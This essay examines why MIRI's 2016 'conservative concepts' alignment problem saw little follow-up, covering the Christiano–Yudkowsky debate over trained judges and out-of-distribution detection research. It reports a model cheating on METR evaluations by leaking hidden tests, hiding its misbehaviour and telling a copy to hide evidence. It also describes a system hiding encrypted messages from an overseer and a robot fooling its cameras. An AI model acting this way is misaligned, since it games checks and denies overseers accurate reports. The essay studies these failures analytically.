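It is hard to be more certain because Soares's post also announced that most of MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". A result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI had been keeping more of its results to itself since early 2017.

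Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry and thought it would make faster progress if it spent less time explaining its work. He doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He also worried that a real insight into alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this danger first. He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, outsiders could neither build on the work nor criticise it, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.

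The secrecy also applied between colleagues. In a later memoir, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalled that she and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If so, a researcher could have worked on conservative concepts without most of the office knowing, so the lack of public mention by former staff is only weak evidence that nobody did.

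Secrecy cannot explain the early silence, though. MIRI published the agenda in July 2016 and did not start withholding much of its research until the following year. In between, Taylor wrote several posts about inductive ambiguity identification, and MIRI was still promoting the agenda. If someone there had made progress on conservative concepts, they would have had little reason to hide it.

### After 2018

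The new programme did not last either. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

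Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the programme and others began new experiments. MIRI listed a few possible plans, such as housing a wider range of approaches, committing to a new one or reusing insights from the programme it had just scaled back. It did not mention reviving the 2016 agenda. The closest thing to conservative concepts in the update was Stuart Armstrong's post on model splintering, which he chose for the year's public highlights. That idea later developed into concept extrapolation.

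MIRI became even less likely to return to the problem in 2024. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected policy and communications to become a higher priority than research. One of its new aims was to increase the chance of an international agreement among major governments.

### Why outsiders did not take over

MIRI's move to other work explains why it published nothing more on the problem after about 2017. It can explain why other researchers published little on it only if few of them had heard of the problem, or if few cared enough to work on it without MIRI.

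The agenda was known among people who followed AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, carried MIRI's August 2016 newsletter, which announced the paper. MIRI ran a workshop on the agenda at a large conference the same month, and Taylor gave a talk about it there. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI, mentioned the new machine-learning agenda on its page about MIRI.

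Some well-placed researchers had heard about the programme before the paper existed. The May 2016 announcement thanked Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for valuable discussion. All three co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the rival agenda that came out a month later. They knew more about applying machine learning than almost anyone at MIRI, and they had probably seen the list that included conservative concepts. Ignorance may explain why machine-learning researchers in general didn't take up the problem, but it is a poor explanation for why the people best placed to do so didn't.

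A lack of interest is more plausible. In August 2016 Soares claimed that MIRI concentrated on the parts of alignment that fit worst with academic and industrial incentives, and that these would be almost entirely neglected without it. He was about to start a fundraising drive, so he had reason to stress how much the field needed MIRI. Still, the small amount of follow-up research on conservative concepts is what one would expect if he was right.

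MIRI also narrowed its outreach. By April 2017 it was focusing on leading AI companies, safety groups and funders, partly because "Concrete Problems" had made broader outreach seem less necessary. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's aim was to make research progress, and that influencing the wider field was not the best use of its time. Taylor likewise decided to choose problems without giving much weight to whether outsiders could understand them.

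So the agenda had active promoters for less than a year. A new research problem usually needs someone to explain it to newcomers and produce a first result that others can improve, and conservative concepts lost the people most likely to do either. MIRI's exit may plausibly have discouraged outside researchers in this way, but none is known to have given it as a reason for not working on the problem.

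It also cannot be the whole explanation, because outsiders worked on some of the agenda's other problems, such as impact measures, even though the same researchers stopped working on those at the same time.

Armstrong's burrito post of June 2017, the one clear piece of direct follow-up, is the strongest evidence that interest barely extended beyond MIRI. Armstrong worked at Oxford, but he was also a MIRI research associate, and in August 2016 Soares had listed him among the five people he expected to make progress on the new agenda's problems.

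## Explanation two: deep-learning researchers saw no separate problem

The people outside MIRI who were best equipped to study conservative concepts were deep-learning researchers. They may have ignored the problem because they expected ordinary training to solve it. On this view, a system that gets enough good feedback should learn what a burrito is much as it learns everything else, so no special method is needed to keep its concept narrow.

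At least one prominent researcher saw no separate problem. Christiano (2016) argued for this view in an exchange with Yudkowsky in March 2016, four months before MIRI published the agenda. For most other researchers, the view can only be inferred from what they chose to work on.

### Problems ready for experiments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, including Christiano, described five research problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and thought discussing extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents could lead to needless speculation. Each problem came with a set-up that a researcher could build or adapt.

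| Problem | Set-up | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | An agent moves a block past obstacles such as vases, in a new random layout each time | Whether it avoids the vases without anyone telling it to |
| Avoiding reward hacking | An agent in a simulation can distort its own perceptions to get more reward | Whether it still pursues the goal in the outside world |
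| Scalable oversight | An agent learns to balance a pole but sees its reward in a random 10% of attempts | How much more slowly it learns than an agent that always sees its reward |
| Safe exploration | Toy environments contain disasters that a clever agent could predict | How often the agent runs into them |
| Robustness to distributional shift | A model trains on one kind of data and then meets another | How well it performs, and whether it knows when it is performing badly |

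Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this paper was more concrete than theirs, and described their own topics as "broader and less well-explored". To study conservative concepts, a researcher could train a generative model on scans of screwdrivers and look at what it produced, which is more or less what the agenda proposed. But it is not obvious what number the researcher should report, because counting the strange screwdrivers requires first deciding which ones are strange.

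Even a very low count would not have been enough. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016. A researcher could not show either with an experiment on screwdrivers.

This was a difference of emphasis. Taylor and colleagues also looked for topics that seemed tractable at the time, and Amodei and colleagues admitted that some of their ideas were preliminary. But anyone choosing between the two papers in the summer of 2016 would have found *Concrete Problems* easier to start with. Its list was still being cited in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* described it as a "commonly cited taxonomy" and compared three of its definitions with real-world safety failures.

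The list's entry on reward hacking describes a problem very similar to conservative concepts, which is not itself on the list. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that sophisticated goals refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks may have to learn. They also noted that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, like the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. An agent might therefore be able to exploit a learned reward function that has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". The tiny screwdriver would be a failure of this kind, with size as the dimension.

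They suggested training the evaluator on adversarial examples, combining several reward functions (for instance by taking the lowest score), and training a second agent to look for situations that the system rates highly but a person would label as bad. Most of these remedies find and correct an evaluator's mistakes or make them harder to exploit, whereas a conservative concept is supposed to be narrow from the start. Still, a researcher who regarded both approaches as solutions to one problem had little reason to treat conservative concepts separately. No source confirms that Amodei, Olah or Steinhardt, whom MIRI had consulted about its programme, thought this way.

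Some readers of Yudkowsky's article on conservative concepts did. One of them suggested in the comments that he was describing a simple classifier with a big penalty on false positives, meaning objects that it wrongly admits. Training would then minimize something like

$$100(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FPR} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FNR} + \lambda R$$

where FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives, R is a penalty on complexity and λ sets how much simplicity matters. The commenter predicted that machine-learning people would interpret the idea this way until someone offered a more concrete proposal.

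The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty comes from training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. This seems right, because trainers can calculate a false positive rate only on objects they have labelled. If a concept sorts all 20,000 objects in the screwdriver example correctly, its false positive rate is zero. Multiplying that rate by 100 adds no penalty for a tiny screwdriver that was never in the data.

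### From a goal concept to a trained judge

In the screwdriver example, the operators fix the concept before the search begins. In learning from human feedback, people rate what the system does, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then trains to get high predicted ratings, people rate its new behaviour, and the process repeats. If the system starts making tiny screwdrivers, the raters see them and mark them down, so the labelled data then include the strange objects that the search has found.

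The idea predates both papers. Taylor and colleagues discuss TAMER, a 2009 framework by Knox and Stone in which a system learns what a human trainer approves of and acts to get that approval in the short term. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict rewards, so that a system could also learn from attempts nobody had rated. From 2017, Christiano and others applied the approach to deep learning, often by asking people which of two results they preferred. The approach later became a standard step in training chatbots.

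With this method, developers no longer have to write down or freeze a definition of the goal before the system starts optimizing. This is probably the main practical reason the conservative concepts problem came to look less urgent, though this too is an inference.

But people can correct the evaluator only if they see the strange object and recognise what is wrong with it. A rater will notice a screwdriver two millimetres long, but not botulinum toxin in an otherwise normal burrito. Developers also often add a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point, which suggests they don't trust the evaluator everywhere.

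### Christiano's argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky had their exchange in the comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The page lists problems in building an AI system that carries out limited tasks, such as painting all cars pink, without doing anything else drastic. The first problem it describes is conservatism.

Christiano distinguished two cases. In the first, people show the AI some burritos and hope it extends the concept to new objects as they intended. He felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, people have a judge, a process they can run, and define a burrito as anything the judge would identify as one given enough time. They then only have to hope that the AI doesn't make mistakes. He thought the second case needed no explicit work on conservative concepts, except perhaps to understand the learner better.

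His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The judge decides correctly whether something is a burrito.
2. The AI gets a reward when it makes something that the judge accepts.
3. The concept "definitely a burrito", which covers only the clear cases, is easy to learn.
4. An AI that has learned this concept can get a high reward by making only clear cases.
5. A capable learner will find and use an easy way to get a high reward.
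6. The AI will therefore make things that are definitely burritos.

Christiano did not state the fifth premise, but the argument needs it. The argument is attractive because it implies that a system can be cautious without anyone designing it to be conservative. A doubtful burrito might get rejected, so a system optimizing for high reward has an incentive to avoid doubtful burritos.

The weak point is the judge. If it wrongly accepts some toxic object, the AI can get the same reward by making that object, even though real burritos are also easy to make. Christiano's first premise excludes this possibility by definition. He was optimistic that people could build a good enough judge, but said this would require solving several big research problems.

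His optimism depended on how powerful the judge would need to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be tough to build, but he thought it probably only had to be modestly more powerful than the AI making the burritos. People could then run the judge on a random 1% or so of burritos, which would allow it to use 50 times the producer's resources on each one it checked.

If making a burrito takes one unit of computing and judging one takes 50, then making 100 burritos and judging one of them takes 150 units, only 50% more than making them without a judge. As long as the AI can't predict which burrito the judge will examine, it has to make all of them well.

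Checking a random sample works better for training than for catching rare disasters. Suppose that the AI poisons one burrito in 100 and that the judge checks a random 1% and always detects poison. On average, the AI will have made 10,000 burritos, 100 of them poisoned, by the time the judge catches one. That doesn't matter if nobody eats anything until training is over, but Taylor and colleagues were hoping for zero significant mistakes.

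More computing power may also not be enough. In their section on informed oversight, Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that generates pictures of cats and hides messages to another system in the lowest-order bits of each image, which would normally be random. It encrypts the messages with the recipient's public key, so only the recipient can read them. An overseer cannot tell the encrypted bits from random ones, even if it is more intelligent than the system it is checking, and having 50 times the resources would not noticeably help.

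Christiano knew that some things are harder to check than to make. He wrote that people can't simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito, and that finding a strategy that lets the judge win was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

He had therefore replaced the conservative concepts problem with the problem of building a judge, which he considered more promising, and left the original problem unsolved. The agenda's screwdriver example, with a fixed set of labelled scans and no judge to consult afterwards, is close to the case he considered hopeless. Because he thought solving the problem was unnecessary with a good judge and hopeless without one, he had a reason not to work on conservative concepts in either case.

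### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky more or less reversed this ranking. He thought generalizing conservatively from sample burritos sounded much simpler than defining an ideal judge, who would have to know about every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that nobody could tamper with and that would not be fooled by poisons its builders had never heard of.

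Three days before setting out his two cases, Christiano had also suggested that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. It would then make the object most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like object.

The puzzle about odd and prime numbers shows how this could produce conservative behaviour. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 50% to the rule "all odd numbers", 30% to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and 20% to "prime numbers from 3 to 19". The number 7 fits all three rules, so it is certain to be in the concept. The number 9 has a probability of 80%, and −1 has only 50%. The AI will choose a prime from 3 to 19, as it would under the agenda's proposal to accept only unambiguous instances.

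Christiano's version has the advantage of still working when no new example is unambiguous. Suppose the AI also gives a 10% probability to the rule that only 3, 5, 13 and 19 qualify, and scales the other rules down to make room. The number 7 would then be ambiguous, so the agenda's proposal would allow no new numbers. But 7 would still have a probability of 90%, so an AI that had to produce a new number could choose it. Similarly, an AI that could not copy any training burrito molecule for molecule could still make a sensible new one.

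Yudkowsky was not convinced that maximizing this probability would always be conservative. In his example, the training set contains fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative examples. The AI might increase the probability by removing every trace of staleness, and then by making the burrito fresher than any that people have ever eaten. He acknowledged that one of the AI's hypotheses might be that a burrito can be too fresh, which could fix the problem automatically.

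He also worried about an AI that learns to model the people who classify burritos. It might show them a weird object whose appearance makes them certain that it is a burrito. The object would have a very high probability of being a burrito under the AI's model of those people. Considering more hypotheses might not help if they all rely on the same human judgment.

Yudkowsky offered this as a rough illustration and conceded that, with enough hypotheses, Christiano's method might be conservative in practice. He thought that building conservatism in directly might still be easier for AI systems not far above human level.

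A real robot had already done something similar on a small scale. A commenter on the same Arbital page retold a story from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The commenter thought the team had fixed this by giving the robot its joint positions. The story supports Yudkowsky's worry that a search will find ways to fool a judge. It also supports Christiano's hope that people can improve the judge when that happens, though the team could do so only because they noticed the problem.

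A broader comment on the page, presumably also by Christiano, explains why he wanted to turn almost all of these issues into ordinary learning problems. Learning had a better track record than solving problems by hand. It also made vague philosophical questions precise, because a better answer would earn a higher reward. And since later researchers would have more powerful learning systems, it made sense to postpone problems those systems might solve and work first on whatever learning could not handle. This last argument would justify leaving conservative concepts alone for years, even if the problem was real.

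Someone, presumably Yudkowsky, replied that people might not find out who was right until it was too late. A toy system could seem to learn a concept perfectly just because its test problems were the same as its training problems. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

Taylor spent part of late 2016 trying to understand this disagreement, which may have taken some attention away from the agenda. But few deep-learning researchers probably read a comment thread on Arbital. If they agreed with Christiano, they had probably reached the same conclusion through their own work.

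### What language models know

Large language models provide good evidence for Christiano's third premise. A current model will readily identify a burrito containing botulinum toxin as unsafe to eat, even if nobody has shown it that burrito as a negative example. Its training data contain a vast amount of text about food and poison, so it doesn't have to infer from five burritos what people want. Hibbard's prediction that molecular smiley faces would not fool an advanced system also looks more plausible than it did.

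Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that MIRI should update on this kind of evidence. He claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard to create an explicit function that people could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but acknowledged that it had never expected advanced AI to fail to understand human values. He thought GPT-4 was already on its way to providing a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, since people can describe an outcome and ask the model about it. He listed edge instantiation among the difficulties that early discussions had emphasized. He left open the separate problem of getting an AI to care about what this function recommends.

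Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. His concern was how to get values into an AI's preferences, rather than into its model of the world. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine, but they were never the main obstacle. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was mostly answering a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making.

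MIRI's older writing gives some support to both Barnett and Yudkowsky. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would "act as programmed" and that the formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. This treats specification as an obstacle, as Barnett says. But it also implies, as Yudkowsky says, that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still not do what people meant.

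Other participants argued about whether a usable source of good judgment helps at all. One pointed out that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which nobody would consider progress on alignment. Another thought the comparison was unfair because a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the AI system and help assess every decision.

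They also disagreed about whether caring should be harder to achieve than understanding. A defender of MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but that wrong preferences need not make it less capable. A critic answered that trainers can penalize wrong preferences just as easily as wrong beliefs, since they choose what to reward. This is true of any behaviour the trainers can evaluate correctly, so the disagreement again depends on the quality of the judge.

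Vojta Kovarik made the comment most relevant to burritos. He accepted that current language models care about people's preferences. But he thought the important question was whether powerful systems will care about them robustly, which includes generalizing correctly and not breaking down when optimization pressure increases a lot.

The evidence from GPT-4 is weakest here. When people ask a model about a burrito, they describe something they have thought of, which is usually fairly ordinary. A system that uses the model's answers as a target would instead search everything it could make for the object with the highest score. In the railway example, one wrong value out of four made a strong search choose the crash almost every time. A model can therefore answer nearly every question about burritos correctly and still be unsafe to use as a target.

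A concept may not need to be perfect, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use, even on data unlike their training set, despite making mistakes on adversarial examples that would not fool a person. The essay suggests that AI systems with strange motivations might be similar. Its view is more optimistic than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motivations to stop smarter-than-human systems from seeking power. Nobody knows how strong a search can become before rare mistakes in a good concept start to matter.

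### When a model satisfies the scorer

Christiano's fifth premise, that a capable learner will take the easy and honest route to a high reward, has held up less well. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

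METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

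The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 270 hours is nearly seven full working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about the same as the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It also thinks the exact wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

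Even so, the result shows that a very capable model can often satisfy a scorer without doing the task in the intended way. It is less clear whether the model could identify the intended way. METR did not test this directly, but it reports that the model also tended to conceal misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. A model that hides something probably has some information about what its overseers would object to. If so, it had roughly the right concept but did not act on it.

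This is only a limited test of Christiano's argument, because he assumed a judge with far more resources than the producer, and the scorers in METR's tasks had bugs that the model could exploit. METR caught much of the cheating when it looked more closely, as a better judge is supposed to. The result is therefore evidence against relying on an ordinary scorer, but it doesn't show whether a much better one would be enough.

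It also doesn't show that MIRI's approach would have worked. An exploit that exposes hidden tests is more like the printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, which the agenda treated as a separate problem, than like a tiny screwdriver. A narrower concept of a correct program would not have helped if the model was pursuing a high score instead of a correct program.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning so that the model would have less reason to hide its intentions there. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may just have learned to avoid detection.

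## Explanation three: out-of-distribution detection took over the question

Researchers may have worked on conservative concepts without using the name. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a large area of machine learning, researchers build detectors that flag inputs unlike a model's training data. A good detector would accept an ordinary new screwdriver and flag a two-millimetre one, which is close to the goal in the 2016 agenda. If OOD detection covers the whole problem, follow-up work seems scarce mostly because it was published under another name.

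### Why the two problems look alike

Taylor and colleagues themselves wrote that good anomaly detection would probably improve many of the existing methods they had considered for conservative concepts. Their other proposal relied on inductive ambiguity identification, and in their section on that problem they said the technical challenge was the same as in "robustness to distributional change", from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Following these cross-references would lead a reader to a problem on the other agenda.

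Modern OOD detection started in about the same place. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes "Concrete Problems" as a call to build methods that cope with changes in the data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple baseline for OOD detection later in 2016, and many other researchers then tried to beat it.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's article expected researchers to translate his idea into something they already knew. The Arbital commenter who read a conservative concept as a classifier with a large penalty for false positives added that any remaining difference should come from ambiguity detection and KWIK learning, which the agenda also discusses. Another comment suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples might already be finding more conservative boundaries.

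OOD detection fits the conservative concepts problem better than the false-positive penalty does, because the penalty needs labelled examples of bad objects, while many OOD detectors need only good ones. These detectors measure what the good examples have in common and flag anything too different. In principle, they could therefore reject a poison that nobody had named, as Yudkowsky hoped a conservative concept would.

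### A score and a threshold

A typical detector gives each input x a score S(x). It accepts x as familiar if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and otherwise flags it as foreign. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) sets out the usual conditions for a detector added to a trained classifier. The detector should keep accuracy high on familiar inputs and reject foreign ones, without retraining the classifier or using foreign examples for calibration.

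Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the classifier's own confidence as the score:

$$S(x) = \max_c \; p(c \mid x)$$

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs. A picture that it gives a 98% probability of being a cat scores 0.98, and one that it splits 55% to 45% scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the first picture and flags the second. Li and colleagues report that simple scores like this one remain highly competitive, despite the many later methods.

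Other detectors use features, the numbers a network computes just before it assigns a class. They often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest class, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

Researchers usually evaluate a detector on a familiar dataset and a foreign one that shares no classes with it. One standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random foreign one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Another measure is the fraction of foreign inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

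Results vary enormously with the foreign dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier, with ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data.

| Foreign test set | Foreign images that the best detector accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set its makers checked by hand | 16.9% |
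| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. But some of the older sets contain pictures that belong to an ImageNet class, and a detector is penalized for correctly accepting one.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a type of fish, labeled "electric ray". ImageNet's human checkers had let all of these pictures through, so they resemble the familiar classes much more than photographs from a separate collection would. They are probably also closer to the edge cases in the agenda, which satisfy a learned concept and would cause no trouble if they obviously fell outside it.

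Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which compare a picture with written class names, and found that adding names for unfamiliar objects helped a lot. With scores based only on the 1,000 familiar names, the models accepted an average of 77.8% of the foreign pictures. The average fell to 58.6% when the researchers added about 19,600 names of similar things outside ImageNet, generated by a language model. It fell to 13.8% when they supplied the correct names of the foreign objects.

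So the models have most of the information they need, but they use it well only when somebody lists the right alternatives. This counts against the idea that OOD detection absorbed the problem, because a conservative concept is supposed to exclude bad cases that nobody has listed.

Detection may also work unusually well on photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector given no foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Detectors trained on foreign examples averaged only about 0.54.

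Mistakes in a test can produce both good and bad scores. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) recorded an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of documents, much worse than guessing. The documents meant to be out-of-distribution were memos, but the model had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an apparent improvement in another test to a detector recognising which dataset a picture came from, not whether its content was new.

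### When a search chooses the input

All these tests draw foreign inputs from a fixed collection. In the screwdriver example, the system instead searches for an object to make. It needs to find only one that the detector wrongly accepts, so a detector that is right 99% of the time can be nearly useless.

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts each bad candidate with probability p, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n bad candidates gets through is

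$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. On average ten bad candidates will get through.

| Bad candidates wrongly accepted | Search over 10 | Search over 1,000 | Search over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

The 16.9% error rate on NINCO is good by the field's standards, but at that rate a search over only 50 bad candidates would have a better than 99.99% chance of finding one that passes.

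The calculation treats mistakes as independent, and often they aren't. If a detector rejects every tiny screwdriver for the same sound reason, a thousand tiny screwdrivers give the search no more chances than one does. The formula also gives only the probability that at least one bad object gets past the detector, and the system might still choose a good one. But it will choose the bad object if that object takes fewer resources to make or scores higher, which is why tiny screwdrivers were a problem. Finally, a real search can use the detector's scores to move towards its mistakes instead of trying candidates at random, so it may find one much faster than the table implies.

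Taylor and colleagues were aware of this gap. They noted that the bad examples that matter in a search are often poorly represented in the training set, and that models trained on many adversarial examples can still be fooled by others. They judged methods that give the correct answer about 95% of the time insufficient where even a single error could be highly undesirable. They also pointed out that the standard guarantees disappear if the data change in response to the system, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a spam filter.

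OOD researchers do study a version of this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, separates ordinary OOD detection from robust detection, which has to flag inputs made to evade the detector. In the attack that *HALO* (2025) defines, the attacker starts with an out-of-distribution input x and looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the detector accept x + δ.

This is a real search, so the field does consider optimization pressure. But the attacker can only make small changes to an existing picture, while a system that makes screwdrivers can start from nothing and choose any size, shape and material it can produce. Robustness to tiny changes around known out-of-distribution examples is weak evidence of robustness across the rest of that range.

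Yudkowsky had the same worry about conservatism itself. He wrote on Arbital that if a system relies on conservatism to prevent disaster, a strong enough search might find a dangerous object even inside a simple, conservative concept. He suggested treating an object as exceptional if it is the only accepted instance with the special property the search is looking for. For example, if all acceptable burritos cost about two dollars to make except one that costs a hundredth of a cent, that cost alone would be a reason to check it. He warned that the rule could defeat itself, because anything the system plans is special at least in having been planned by the system. Standard OOD tests have no counterpart to this rule, since their only goal is to distinguish familiar inputs from foreign ones.

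### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection to the field. They argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise foreign ones, because its training doesn't require it to learn what sets them apart. Detectors based on confidence test whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to use, and detectors based on features test whether an input's features are unusual, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

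In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks sorted them with about 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

High confidence is also a poor sign that an image is familiar. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the classifier's outputs and set at the usual threshold accepted an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier can have low confidence in any one label even when the image is familiar.

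To find out how much a better detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier given the features of both familiar and foreign images. Real detectors don't get this help, so the oracle's remaining error roughly measures the error that no method using those features can remove. On a difficult test set, the oracle's error was still over 5% with features from the largest model they tried, which had been trained on images from across the internet. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, mostly because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that were useful for one foreign dataset were often the wrong ones for another.

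This is a problem for the agenda's own proposal to compress screwdrivers into a few important features and generate new ones that match on those. Which features are important depends on what could go wrong. If all the screwdrivers and other objects in the training data are of normal size, size doesn't help distinguish screwdrivers from the rest. A network could easily discard it, and a detector that uses the network's features would then fail to flag a tiny screwdriver as unusual.

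Burritos make the problem harder because the boundary has to enclose the objects that cause the images, while an image detector compares only the images. Giving the detector a chemical analysis as well would help only if the system's features kept the relevant part. None of the ten training examples contains toxin, so the system can learn to separate burritos from other things without representing toxin.

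An obvious remedy is to add a class called "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, presumably because they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. Adding a single poisoned burrito to the training set has the same weakness.

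Another remedy is to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever has low probability under the model. Li and colleagues show with a small example that a better model can make a worse detector. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, foreign numbers follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar numbers ranks every number by its distance from 0, so it ranks −3 as more foreign than 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches about 0.92, the highest AUROC possible for these two curves.

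This example is less discouraging for conservative concepts than it looks. The wrong model does well only because the foreign numbers lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to about 0.08, while the accurate model's would stay at 0.86. Someone who doesn't know where the bad cases lie has good reason to prefer the accurate model, even if it is not the best detector for any particular test.

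Balachandran considers his own results complementary to this criticism. After correcting the faulty test, he found that a reader trained with foreign examples could recover the signal well, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 settings. No detector trained only on familiar data matched this performance. In his case, the features contained the distinguishing information, but the detectors did not pick out the useful part.

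### Accepting the sixth burrito

A detector can reject unfamiliar inputs, and in most applications that is a good outcome. For example, it can flag an unfamiliar X-ray and pass it to a doctor. But the system in the agenda has to make something, so its concept must also contain at least one object that it can produce.

The 95% threshold partly meets this requirement. A detector must accept most new familiar examples, so a rule that admits only the training set would fail. But those examples come from the same source as the training data. If the system lacks the original shades of paint, everything it makes will differ harmlessly from the training data, and a sensitive detector could flag all of it.

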